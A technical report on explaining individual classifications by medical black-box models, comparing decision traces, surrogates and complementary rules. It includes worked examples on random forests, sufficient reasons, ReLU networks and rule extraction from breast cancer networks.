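# Explaining why a black-box model classified a patient as it did: tracing the model's decision and substituting readable rules

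## What it means to explain one patient's classification

A classifier is a computer program that takes a set of measurements and returns a class, such as "healthy" or "diseased". Medical classifiers propose diagnoses, sort patients by risk and assign them to subgroups that may need different treatment. Most are now built by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program to fit many examples whose correct class is known. A classifier that gives no reasons for its individual decisions is called a black box, even if it classifies new patients well. Research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply those reasons.

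Lötsch, Kringel and Ultsch (2021) open *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Biomedicine*, a review for physicians as much as programmers, with a small demonstration of the problem. They took six laboratory markers for each of 111,686 blood cells from 100 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and 100 healthy people. They then drew a sample of 3,000 cells and trained a decision tree and a support vector machine to tell the two groups apart. On the 450 cells (15% of the sample) held back for validation, the tree reached an accuracy of 0.7711 and the support vector machine 0.7689, a difference of one cell (347 correct against 346).

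The tree has a single condition. It assigns a cell to the disease class if the expression of a marker called CD19 is 2.9 or more, and to the healthy class otherwise. A haematologist knows CD19 as a protein on B cells, the white blood cells in which this leukaemia arises, and can explain it to a patient. The support vector machine instead maps the six measurements into a space of many more dimensions and separates the classes there with a flat surface called a hyperplane. The reason for its diagnosis is that the cell lay on the disease side of the hyperplane, which is true but doesn't help a doctor explain the diagnosis to a patient.

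The readable rule misclassifies 103 of the 450 cells, probably in part because healthy people have B cells too. It also classifies cells rather than people. *opdisDownsampling* (Lotsch, Malkusch and Ultsch, 2026), the documentation of the data, lists 55,843 cells from each group. Diagnosing a person would require a further step, such as a limit on the share of cells above 2.9, and an honest explanation of the diagnosis would have to include that step.

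### Readable and unreadable classifiers

The decision tree is a symbolic classifier because it decides by explicit conditions on named variables, which a specialist can read. The support vector machine is subsymbolic, meaning that its decision depends on many numerical parts at once and does not reduce to a short rule. Neural networks, which pass the measurements through layers of weighted sums, are also subsymbolic. *Knowledge Generation with Rule Induction in Cancer Omics* puts random forests in the same group, although they are built from decision trees. A random forest often has hundreds of trees or more, each grown on a somewhat different random draw of the data, and the majority vote of the trees determines the class. A specialist can read any one tree but cannot keep them all in mind, and the vote count does not show which conditions decided the result.

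So whether a model is a black box depends partly on its size. Lötsch and colleagues point out that a single decision tree may contain hundreds of conditions, while people can handle about seven items at a time, give or take two. A tree that large is in practice a black box, even though it is symbolic.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model that someone constructs after training, without changing the model. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, and a local explanation covers one output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) follows an earlier survey in treating these as separate problems. This is right, because a doctor can know which variables matter most across a hospital's patients and still be unable to tell a patient why the model put her in the high-risk group.

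### Agreement with the truth and agreement with the model

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a classifier's output matches the true label. It can make a poor classifier look good when one class is rare. Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, used a model that flags asthma patients likely to need emergency or inpatient care within a year. Of the 14,644 patients in the test data, 218 needed such care. The model's accuracy was 90.6%, but a program that flagged nobody would have scored 98.5%.

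Balanced accuracy removes this distortion. It is the mean of sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The asthma model had a sensitivity of 70.2% and a specificity of 90.91%, so its balanced accuracy was about 80.5%. The program that flags nobody gets 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. The classes in the leukaemia data are equal in size, so plain accuracy is little distorted there.

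Unlike accuracy, fidelity compares two models' outputs with each other, not with the true labels. If a patient's true label is *y*, the black box's output on that patient's values is *f(x)* and a simpler model's output is *g(x)*, then the black box's accuracy is how often *f(x)* = *y*, and the simpler model's fidelity is how often *g(x)* = *f(x)*. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning a neural network into a list of rules, uses this definition of fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) instead averages the squared difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, so a lower figure means higher fidelity. Under either definition, a simple model can score well by copying the black box's mistakes.

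Two models can also be equally accurate and still disagree about many cases. In the leukaemia example, the tree misclassified 103 of the 450 validation cells and the support vector machine misclassified 104. Given only these counts, the two could have disagreed about as few as one cell, if their mistakes overlapped as far as possible, or as many as 207, if they never misclassified the same cell. With no overlap, the CD19 rule would have matched the support vector machine on only 54% of the cells.

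### Three accounts of the same assignment

Suppose the support vector machine has put a cell in the disease class and a doctor wants to know why. One way to answer is with a decision trace, an account of one classification derived from the model's own internal steps. Here the trace would give the cell's position relative to the hyperplane and the training examples that led the model to place it on that side. For a random forest, it would give the patient's path down each tree and each tree's vote. A trace shows what the model computed for this patient, but it is long, and whoever shortens it has to decide what to leave out.

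Another approach is to imitate the model without examining its internals. One can run the support vector machine on many cells, record its labels, right or wrong, and fit a small decision tree to them. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs and read in its place. A surrogate is global if fitted to a whole cohort and local if fitted around one patient. It shows which simple rule would give nearly the same outputs as the model, either in general or for patients like this one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates a local surrogate with a patient classified as having flu. The doctor sees sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

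The third account, a complementary rule model, is a symbolic classifier trained on the true labels, without using the black box's outputs. It explains what distinguishes the patients in one group from those in another. The CD19 rule comes from such a model. The tree learned it from the diagnoses and would have learned the same rule without the support vector machine.

A surrogate and a complementary rule model may look identical but differ in the labels they are trained on. The experiments in *NN2Rules* include a complementary decision tree trained on the original data and a surrogate tree trained on the same cases with the neural network's labels in place of the true ones. The difference matters most for patients the black box misclassifies. With two classes, no rule can match both the model's label and the true label for such a patient. Complementary rules are trained to predict the true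 label, so the more accurate they are for these patients, the more often they will contradict the output they are supposed to explain.

*Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results* (Luo, 2016) shows how easily rules about patients can be mistaken for an account of a model's decision. Luo's system uses two models to predict whether a patient will be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year. The first makes the prediction and can be of any complexity. The second is a set of rules mined from past patient records, for instance that a prescription of an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug) together with a body mass index of 35 or more points to diabetes. When the first model flags a patient, the system displays the rules that fit the patient. Luo describes each rule as a reason why the patient received that prediction, but the system's design does not support so strong a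 claim. The rules may use only variables that the predictor also uses, but they have no other connection to it. The system would display the same rules for a different predictor that used the same variables and flagged the same patient.

Luo reports that the rules explained 87.4% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would develop diabetes. This figure measures coverage, the share of patients to whom some explanation applies, not fidelity. It also leaves out the patients flagged in error, who may be most of those flagged. In Zhang and Luo's later asthma study, which uses the same method, the model flagged 1,464 patients, of whom 153 went on to need hospital care. For the other 1,311, the screen would have shown any rule that fitted as a reason for a prediction that turned out to be false.

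Lötsch and colleagues describe two ways to make a subsymbolic classifier's assignments understandable, using a study of pain sensitivity as their example. One can analyse the classifier further to extract the decision process for each case, or add symbolic rules that explain the group assignment, "although the exact decision process may differ from that of subsymbolic AI". That qualification is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the end of the same review, where they count an algorithm as XAI only if a medical professional can see its exact decision-making process. By that standard, the added rules do not explain the black box. They could qualify only as a classifier in their own right, if a hospital used them to make the decision.

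The review also blurs the distinction when it lists LIME among the methods for identifying a black box's decision process, alongside inspecting representative trees from a forest. Most other writers class LIME as a surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced it, describe it as approximating the classifier locally with an interpretable model, and Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* presents it as a concrete case of local surrogate models. This report also treats LIME as a surrogate, which is the better label because LIME uses only the black box's inputs and outputs.

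### What the explanation is for

Which of these accounts a person needs depends on how she plans to use it. Someone checking a model wants to know whether it relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, so a model could appear accurate by using the number. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* retells another well-known case, in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Hospitals had treated the patients with asthma earlier and more aggressively, but the model had no variable for treatment. A trace could expose such a shortcut, and so could a surrogate of tested fidelity. Complementary rules can also reveal a misleading pattern in the records, which any model trained on them may pick up, but they cannot show whether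 the black box relies on it.

A faithful explanation of a model may not justify a treatment. Critics discussed by Hatherley and colleagues point out that it does not make a bad model's output acceptable. Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations can help even when they do not reproduce the model's reasoning. They note that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw highlighted regions of the image as well as the system's output. To justify a treatment, a doctor needs evidence that the patient belongs to a group that benefits from it, and a complementary rule of known accuracy may serve very well as that evidence. But she should then present the rule as her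 own reason for acting, not as the basis of the model's output.

A patient who contests a decision has stricter needs, because if her record contains a wrong value, she has to know whether the output depended on it. A complementary rule could lead her to dispute a body mass index that the model gave almost no weight. She needs a trace, or a surrogate whose fidelity has been checked for patients similar to her. Sometimes the simplest remedy is to correct the record and run the model again.

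Finally, researchers may want to learn about the disease itself, and a black box can make this harder because a surrogate describes the disease only as the model has captured it. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical values. Several surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Rules trained on the patients' true groups do not depend on the black box. In a study of chronic pain, *Machine Learning and Pathway Analysis-Based Discovery of Metabolomic Markers*, sleep problems consistently appeared at the top of the rules that separated one subgroup of patients from the rest, and the researchers went on to treat sleep as a central factor in that cohort.

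No such rule can settle whether poor sleep worsens pain or pain ruins sleep. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar argument about black boxes in general. Testing a model's predictions means comparing them with outcomes, and testing an explanation means comparing it with the model. Neither test checks anything against the mechanism of the disease, so perfect scores on both would not establish what that mechanism is. At best the explanation suggests a hypothesis, which needs support from theory or experiments on the disease.

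## Reading the decision paths of trees and forests

A decision trace is easiest to obtain for a single decision tree, because the tree already contains it. Each node compares one variable with a threshold, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds a class. To trace a patient's classification, we start at the top node, follow the branch that matches her value, and repeat this until we reach a leaf. The conditions along the path, joined by "and", form a rule that applies to her and to everyone else who ends in the same leaf. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) treat this rule as the explanation of the tree's prediction in *REASONX*, a tool for querying decision trees.

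The rule can include conditions that did not affect the result. For example, a hypothetical tree might classify a patient as high-risk if her systolic blood pressure is below 100, and otherwise only if her lactate is above 2.5. (Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen.) A patient with a pressure of 110 and a lactate of 3.1 follows the path "pressure at least 100 and lactate above 2.5", but she would have been classified as high-risk even if her pressure had been below 100.

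### Listing a forest's paths and votes

Suppose the tree above is the second of five in a random forest. The forest's trace consists of each tree's path and vote. The patient is 72 years old, with a systolic pressure of 95 and a lactate of 3.1. The last three columns of the table show how the trees would vote if one of her values were different.

| Tree | Rule | This patient | Age 50 | Pressure 120 | Lactate 1.0 |
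|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High if lactate is above 2.0 | High | High | High | Low |
| 2 | High if pressure is below 100, otherwise high only if lactate is above 2.5 | High | High | High | High |
| 3 | High if lactate is above 2.5 and age is above 60 | High | Low | High | Low |
| 4 | Low if pressure is at least 90, otherwise high | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 5 | Low if age is below 75, otherwise high | Low | Low | Low | Low |
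| Forest | Majority | High, 3 to 2 | Low, 3 to 2 | High, 3 to 2 | Low, 4 to 1 |

Anyone listing the trees' votes should first check how the software combines them. The original random forest takes the majority vote, but Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, point out that the widely used scikit-learn library uses the trees' probability estimates. The two methods can disagree. If two trees put the risk at 55% and a third puts it at 10%, the majority vote is for high risk, but the average is 40%.

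The full list for this patient has only five paths, but a forest of 500 trees with six conditions on each path would give her 3,000 conditions, all of them true. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes the rules of such models as rarely human-interpretable. Length is one reason, and another is that the same variable recurs with different thresholds on both winning and losing paths. This patient's pressure of 95, for example, is low enough to win tree 2's vote but not tree 4's. Like the vote count, the list does not show which conditions decided the result.

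Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, shorten the list in three steps. First, they discard the trees that voted against the forest's result. From the rest, they keep those with the best trade-offs between tree accuracy, path length and how well the path's rule performs on test data. Finally, they pool the conditions on the remaining paths and merge repeated conditions on the same variable. If all three winning trees in the example were kept, the merged list would be "lactate above 2.5, pressure below 100, age above 60".

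Allana and colleagues call such explanations faithful because the conditions come from inside the model. Each condition does, but that does not make the list as a whole a reliable account of the vote. If the selection kept only trees 1 and 2, the list would be "lactate above 2.0 and pressure below 100". A 50-year-old with a lactate of 2.2 and a pressure of 95 meets both conditions, but the forest classifies her as low-risk by 3 votes to 2.

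### Crediting each split with a change in risk

Path contributions replace the list of conditions with one number per variable. Every node in a tree holds some of the training patients, and the share of them who had the outcome is the predicted risk at that node. This risk changes at each split on a patient's path, and the method credits the change to the variable that the split tests. The contributions therefore add up exactly:

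risk at the leaf = risk at the root + the sum of the changes at the splits

For a forest that averages its trees' predicted risks, one averages the root risks and the contributions as well.

Suppose a tree is trained on 400 patients, 100 in each combination of high or low lactate and older or younger age. Among the older patients with high lactate, 90 deteriorated, as did 10 in each of the other three groups. The risk at the root is 120 out of 400, or 30%. If the tree splits on lactate first, an older patient with high lactate moves to a node with a risk of 50% (100 out of 200), and the split on age then raises her risk to 90%. Lactate gets credit for 20 percentage points of the increase and age for 40.

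If the tree splits on age first, age gets 20 points and lactate gets 40. The two trees make the same prediction for every patient, so the difference in credit comes entirely from the order of the splits. A forest mixes different orders, but how often each order appears depends on how its trees happened to grow. Shapley values, which average over all possible orders, would give each variable 30 points here.

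Another weakness is that a tree gives no credit to a variable it did not test on the patient's path. In tree 2 of the five-tree forest, all the credit goes to pressure and none to lactate, although a lactate of 3.1 would have produced the same vote at any pressure. Path contributions correctly describe how the predicted risk built up along the path, but they do not show how the prediction would change if a value were different.

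### The values that fix the result

Sufficient reasons address that problem. Let *f* be the model, *x* the patient and *S* a set of variables. *S* is sufficient if *f(z)* = *f(x)* for every possible patient *z* with the same values as *x* on the variables in *S*. It is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient and removing any variable from it would break this guarantee.

Some researchers call sufficient reasons prime-implicant explanations. In logic, an implicant is a combination of conditions that guarantees a statement, and it is prime if none of the conditions is superfluous. Others call them abductive explanations. A sufficient reason has no superfluous variables, but it does not always have the fewest possible, since a patient may have one sufficient reason with two values and another with three.

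In the five-tree example, lactate and age together are a sufficient reason. With her lactate at 3.1 and age at 72, trees 1 and 3 vote high whatever her pressure is. Tree 2 also votes high, because a pressure below 100 gives a high vote directly and a higher pressure leads to the test on lactate, which gives a high vote at 3.1. These three votes are a majority regardless of how trees 4 and 5 vote.

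Neither lactate nor age is enough alone, even when combined with pressure. In the table, a 50-year-old with the same lactate and pressure is in the low-risk group, and so is a 72-year-old with the same pressure of 95 and a lactate of 1.0. Lactate and age together are therefore the only sufficient reason for this patient. Pressure is unnecessary, although it is the only variable on her path through tree 2, which voted with the majority.

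This helps a patient who disputes her record. If the reading of 95 is wrong, correcting it cannot change the forest's result, but a mistake in her recorded lactate or age might have determined the result.

Taken literally, though, the reason covers only patients who are exactly 72 and have a lactate of exactly 3.1. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man whose height of 1.82 m and weight of 90 kg suffice for a prediction of disease risk. That explanation does not cover a man who is 1.81 m tall. The researchers therefore widen each value to a range in which the guarantee still holds. In the five-tree forest, the ranges are lactate above 2.5 and age above 60. A doctor could tell the patient that this model puts everyone over 60 with a lactate above 2.5 in the high-risk group, without exception. Outcome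 data would be needed to check whether such patients really deteriorate more often.

Many patients' classifications have more than one sufficient reason. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives the example of Susan, whom a decision tree classifies as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type suffice for the result, and so do her age and weight. Losing weight would not change the classification, because her age and blood type would still be enough, but a doctor who mentioned only age and weight might lead her to think it would. The result would change only if she were younger or differed in both weight and blood type.

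### How solvers find a sufficient reason

The five-tree forest is small enough to check by hand. A forest treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike, and the thresholds here divide each variable into three ranges, so there are 27 kinds of patient. With 20 variables and ten thresholds for each, there would be 11²⁰ kinds, or more than 100 billion billion.

Izza and Marques-Silva instead use a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. They write each path as a condition, "if the patient meets these tests, this tree votes for this class", and require each tree to vote exactly once. They then fix the values under examination and require the forest's prediction to be a different class. Any solution describes a patient who shares those values but is classified differently, which shows that the values are not sufficient. If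 no solution exists, the values are sufficient.

One check settles one set of values. To reach a sufficient reason, a simple procedure described by Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, starts with all the patient's values and tries to drop them one at a time. For the 72-year-old it might go as follows:

1. Drop age. The solver finds a 50-year-old with the same pressure and lactate who is in the low-risk group, so age stays.
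2. Drop pressure. With age and lactate fixed, there is no patient with a different result, so pressure goes.
3. Drop lactate. With only age fixed, the solver finds a 72-year-old with a lactate of 1.0 and a low-risk result, so lactate stays.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Finding the reason with the fewest values, though, takes a harder kind of search. When a patient has several sufficient reasons, the one the procedure finds depends on the order in which it tries the variables. Trying Susan's blood type first would leave age and weight, while trying her weight first would leave age and blood type. Software that displays a single reason makes this choice for the doctor, perhaps based only on the order of the columns in a data file.

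Boosted trees need a different check. They are trained one after another, each adding a positive or negative weight to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. For each rival class, the solver searches among possible patients who share the fixed values for the one whose scores most favor that class over the predicted one. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the fixed values are sufficient.

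The guarantee covers every combination of the remaining values, including combinations that no patient could have. A variable may therefore stay in the reason only because an impossible combination would change the classification without it. Adding medical constraints to the solver's conditions can exclude these combinations, but someone has to specify the constraints correctly.

### What the search costs

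Each check can be hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare single trees with ensembles, which combine many trees. For a single tree, the time needed to check whether a set of values is sufficient grows moderately with the size of the tree. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The check stays hard even when the trees are very small, but not when there are only a few of them.

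Such results concern the worst case, and ordinary forests are often much easier. Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees on 32 public data sets. On a laptop, their program averaged less than a second per case for all but three of the data sets.

More recent work has made the explanations more general. Izza and colleagues (2025) searched for the widest possible ranges on 12 data sets. Their best solver took about 33 seconds on average and about three minutes on the slowest data set, and it never reached the 15-minute limit. For boosted trees, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that all 3,755 searches for a sufficient reason finished within the limit of five minutes each. Hu and colleagues' method took an average of 0.72 seconds on 21 tabular data sets, where the boosted models had about 400 distinct paths, but about an hour per image on handwritten digits, where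 there were more than 10,000 paths.

Ji and Darwiche do most of the computation in advance by translating the whole forest into a logical circuit, from which a program can list all the sufficient reasons for a patient's classification. For a forest of 100 trees trained on thyroid data, the translation took about 37 minutes for each class. Listing the reasons then took 0.03 seconds per case, and each case had 3.5 reasons on average.

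So for forests of about 100 shallow trees, computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. It is less clear whether this holds for 500 or 1,500 trees grown to full depth, because the trees in Izza and Marques-Silva's experiments were at most eight levels deep, and those in Ji and Darwiche's at most four.

Even when the solver is fast, its answer may be too long to use. In tests by Izza and colleagues, the average sufficient reason contained 32 of the 60 variables in a set of sonar measurements. In a heart disease data set it contained 6 of 13, which a doctor could still go through with a patient. There can also be too many reasons. Ji and Darwiche found an average of 761 per case for a forest of only 16 trees on data with 34 variables. Yet in each of their 19 data sets, changing fewer than two variables, on average, was enough to reverse a decision. A doctor may find it more useful to know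 that one changed measurement would reverse the result than to know any of the 761 reasons.

### Turning the forest into one tree

One can convert the forest into a single tree that gives the same result for every possible patient, instead of explaining one vote at a time. The simplest method is to attach a copy of tree 2 to every leaf of tree 1, a copy of tree 3 to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then holds one vote from every tree, and one replaces these votes with the majority class. Finally, one removes branches that no patient can reach, such as "lactate above 2.5" below "lactate 2.0 or less", and merges branches that lead to the same class.

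The five trees in the example have 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 leaves, so the stacked tree has 72 before any simplification. With a suitable order of splits, ten are enough:

- If lactate is above 2.5, the risk is high if age is above 60 or pressure is below 90.
- If lactate is above 2.0 but not above 2.5, the risk is high if pressure is below 90, or if pressure is below 100 and age is at least 75.
- If lactate is 2.0 or less, the risk is high only if pressure is below 90 and age is at least 75.

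In all other cases the risk is low. This tree is constructed to agree with the forest in every case, whereas a surrogate fitted to examples may differ from the model on cases nobody tried. The 72-year-old's path through the tree is "lactate above 2.5 and age above 60", which matches her sufficient reason, but only because of the order of the splits. An equally exact tree that split on pressure first would include pressure in her path again, so even an exact tree's path may include a condition that made no difference.

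The conversion often fails because the resulting tree is too large. Stacking *k* trees with *m* leaves each gives up to *m* to the power of *k* leaves. For three trees with 16 leaves each, the limit is 4,096 leaves, but for 100 such trees it is a number with 121 digits. This helps explain why Bassan and colleagues found ensembles of only a few trees manageable.

Simplification can reduce the number greatly or hardly at all. Ji and Darwiche list the results of an earlier experiment that converted forests into decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that separate branches can rejoin. One forest of 100 trees and 2,904 nodes shrank to a diagram of 15 nodes. A forest for appendicitis data, with 50 trees, 630 nodes and seven variables, grew to more than 1.1 million nodes. Another forest, with 15 trees and 465 nodes, grew to 33.9 million. Unfolding such a diagram into an ordinary tree cannot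 make it smaller.

When the tree that exactly reproduces a forest's predictions is too large to read, a shorter tree can be used instead, but it will not match the forest exactly. Picking a representative tree and condensing the rules with inTrees, two of the methods compared in *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), both have this limitation.

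## Tracing a decision through a neural network or support vector machine

A neural network's decision can be traced exactly, even though the network has no branches to follow. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With ReLU, each neuron is either on for a given patient, and passes its sum along unchanged, or off, and contributes nothing. Without the neurons that are off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which amounts to a single linear formula in the patient's measurements.

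### One patient's exact formula

Suppose a network takes two measurements, x1 and x2, and has two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the inputs and the output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − 2)
- score = 2·h1 + 3·h2 − 1

A score above zero puts the patient in the disease class. Each combination of on and off neurons covers one region of possible patients, and each region has its own formula.

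| Neurons on | Region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h1 only | x1 above x2, x2 at most 2 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1 |
| h2 only | x1 at most x2, x2 above 2 | 3·x2 − 7 |
| Both | x1 above x2, x2 above 2 | 2·x1 + x2 − 7 |
| Neither | x1 at most x2, x2 at most 2 | −1 |

Patient A has the values (2, 1). Only h1 is on, and it equals 1, so her score is 2 − 1 = 1. Patient B has the values (1, 4). Only h2 is on, and it equals 2, so his score is 6 − 1 = 5. The network puts both in the disease class but uses a different formula for each. A slightly higher x2 would lower A's score and raise B's, so a doctor cannot tell them both the same thing about x2.

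The formula is also valid only inside its region. If A's x2 turns out to be 4, her old formula gives a score of −5, but the network gives 5, because h1 switches off and h2 switches on. With an x2 between 1.5 and about 2.3, the network would have classified her as healthy. So for a patient who disputes her record, a sufficient reason is safer than the formula. B's x2 of 4 is sufficient on its own, since h1 is never negative and can only raise his score, but A's result depends on both of her values.

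Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived such formulas for networks with any number of layers. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write them with matrices. For a network with two hidden layers, let W0, W1 and w2 hold the weights from each layer to the next. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The weights in the patient's formula are then

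w2 · D2 · W1 · D1 · W0

and the constants combine in a similar way. Each hidden neuron also supplies one inequality, which states whether its sum is above or below zero. Together the inequalities mark out the region, and everyone inside it has the same formula.

### Why the formula stops being readable

Writing down one patient's exact formula takes little more work than classifying her, but as the network grows, the formula soon becomes too long for a doctor to read or use. The breast cancer networks described below take about 1,000 gene measurements and have 144 hidden neurons. A ReLU network of that size would give each patient a formula with about 1,000 weights, which would hold only as long as 144 inequalities did, each with up to 1,000 measurements.

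Listing all the regions in advance is no easier. Even a small network that Sudjianto and colleagues built by hand, with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has 22 regions. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that even counting the regions is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

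Many regions are also too small to be informative. Sudjianto and colleagues found that in networks with very many parameters, some regions contain only one training case. The formula for such a region correctly describes the computation, but there are no other patients on whom to check whether its weights make medical sense. Sudjianto and colleagues merge these regions with larger neighbours, which shortens the account, but the merged model no longer computes exactly what the network did.

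### Rules from the layers or from the outputs

Another option is to turn the network into rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on this, the earliest from 1988. Decompositional methods extract rules from the network's neurons or layers and combine them into rules about the inputs. Pedagogical methods ignore the internals and fit rules to the network's outputs, producing a global surrogate. According to *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, one pedagogical method, REFNE, also generates new cases with random values and labels them with the network's output. These cases cover more of the possible inputs, but some may describe patients who could not exist.

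A decompositional method can be exact. *NN2Rules* gives the example of a small network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe from their colour and size. Each of its two hidden neurons reduces to a few conditions, each with a linear formula. Combining them gives the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. This rule gives the same answer as the network for every combination of colour and size.

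The same procedure gave a far longer list for a network with nine hidden neurons that predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. The high-income class alone needed 12,802 exact rules, which is too many to read and far more than the 1,793 distinct high-income cases in the training data. Dropping the rules that fitted no training case left 553. This shorter list only approximated the network, but agreed with it on 99.2% of test cases.

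The experiment also shows an advantage of starting from the network's weights. A decision tree fitted to the network's outputs agreed with the network on 94.9% of all test cases, but on only 85.5% of those the network misclassified. The 553 rules agreed with it on 98.2% of the misclassified cases. A pedagogical tree learns from the training data, where the cases a network misclassifies are often rare or noisy. Misclassified patients also have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

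### How ECLAIRE extracts rules

*NN2Rules* requires every input to be a category, and it becomes unwieldy even for small networks. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, gave up exactness in order to handle larger ones. Their method, ECLAIRE, could be applied as follows to a network that predicts from gene activity whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors (ER-positive) or not (ER-negative):

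1. Run the training patients through the network and record the class it predicts for each, ignoring the true labels.
2. Record the output of every neuron in one hidden layer for the same patients.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the network's class from these outputs, and convert the tree into rules. One of them might be "if neuron 5 is above 0.7 and neuron 9 is at most 0.2, the class is ER-positive".
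4. Mark each patient as meeting or not meeting the conditions of this rule, and train another tree to predict the marks from the genes. It might find that patients with gene A above 0.4 and gene B at most 0.3 meet them.
5. Join the two results into a rule about genes: "if gene A is above 0.4 and gene B is at most 0.3, the class is ER-positive".
6. Do the same for the remaining rules and hidden layers, and pool all the rules about genes. A new patient gets the class that most of her matching rules support, or a default class if none match.

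The trees in steps 3 and 4 are fitted to examples, so each may introduce errors. ECLAIRE handles every hidden layer separately, without following the computation from one layer to the next. Its rules are therefore a surrogate that draws on the network's internals, not a decision trace.

An older method, REM-D, works backward from the output one layer at a time. It replaces each condition on a neuron with rules about the layer before, until only conditions on the inputs remain. If a rule has three conditions and each has four possible replacements, this produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer can multiply them again. ECLAIRE avoids this growth by replacing all the conditions of a rule at once. Like ECLAIRE, REM-D is an approximation, because it fits decision trees to examples.

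### Rules for breast cancer

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues tested REM-D on METABRIC, a data set of 1,980 breast cancer patients. One network predicted ER status from the activity of 1,000 genes and was right for 95.7% of test patients. REM-D turned it into a median of 103 rules, with about five conditions each. The rules were right for 92.1% of patients and agreed with the network for 92.6% (their fidelity), so they would contradict it about 29 times in a test group of 396. These disagreements matter because ER status helps determine whether a patient can benefit from hormone therapy.

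Another network predicted whether a tumour was ductal or lobular, the two most common types by appearance under the microscope. From this network, REM-D produced a median of 137 rules with a fidelity of 88.4%. The network was 88.2% accurate and the rules were 88.6% accurate, but calling every tumour ductal would have been 91.3% accurate, because 1,547 of the 1,694 tumours were ductal.

To show what a doctor would see, Shams and colleagues made up a patient from random numbers and listed the rules that supported her classification as ductal. One rule required the activity of the gene CDH1 to be above 0.32 and that of PSMD7 above 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every ductal rule that mentioned CDH1 set a minimum for its activity, and almost 80% of the lobular rules that mentioned it set a maximum. This fits earlier findings that CDH1 is less active in lobular tumours. It is good evidence that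 the rules capture something real about the disease, but weaker evidence about how the network classifies tumours, since rules trained on the true tumour types might well have picked out CDH1 too.

Shams and colleagues trained the tumour-type network five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the patients, and the number of rules they extracted ranged from 6 to 240. They suggest that some of the networks were inherently easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the way REM-D multiplies rules from layer to layer. Their results support this, because ECLAIRE's rule counts varied much less on the same kind of network. A short list of rules may therefore reflect the extraction method more than the simplicity of the network's decision.

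Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared both methods with a pedagogical one that fitted rules only to the network's outputs. The table gives averages over five splits of the METABRIC data.

| Method | Rules, ER status | Fidelity, ER status | Rules, tumour type | Fidelity, tumour type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 48 | 94.7% | 30 | 89.4% |
| REM-D | 1,573 | 92.3% | 71 | 89.4% |
| Pedagogical rules | 22 | 93.0% | 13 | 89.3% |

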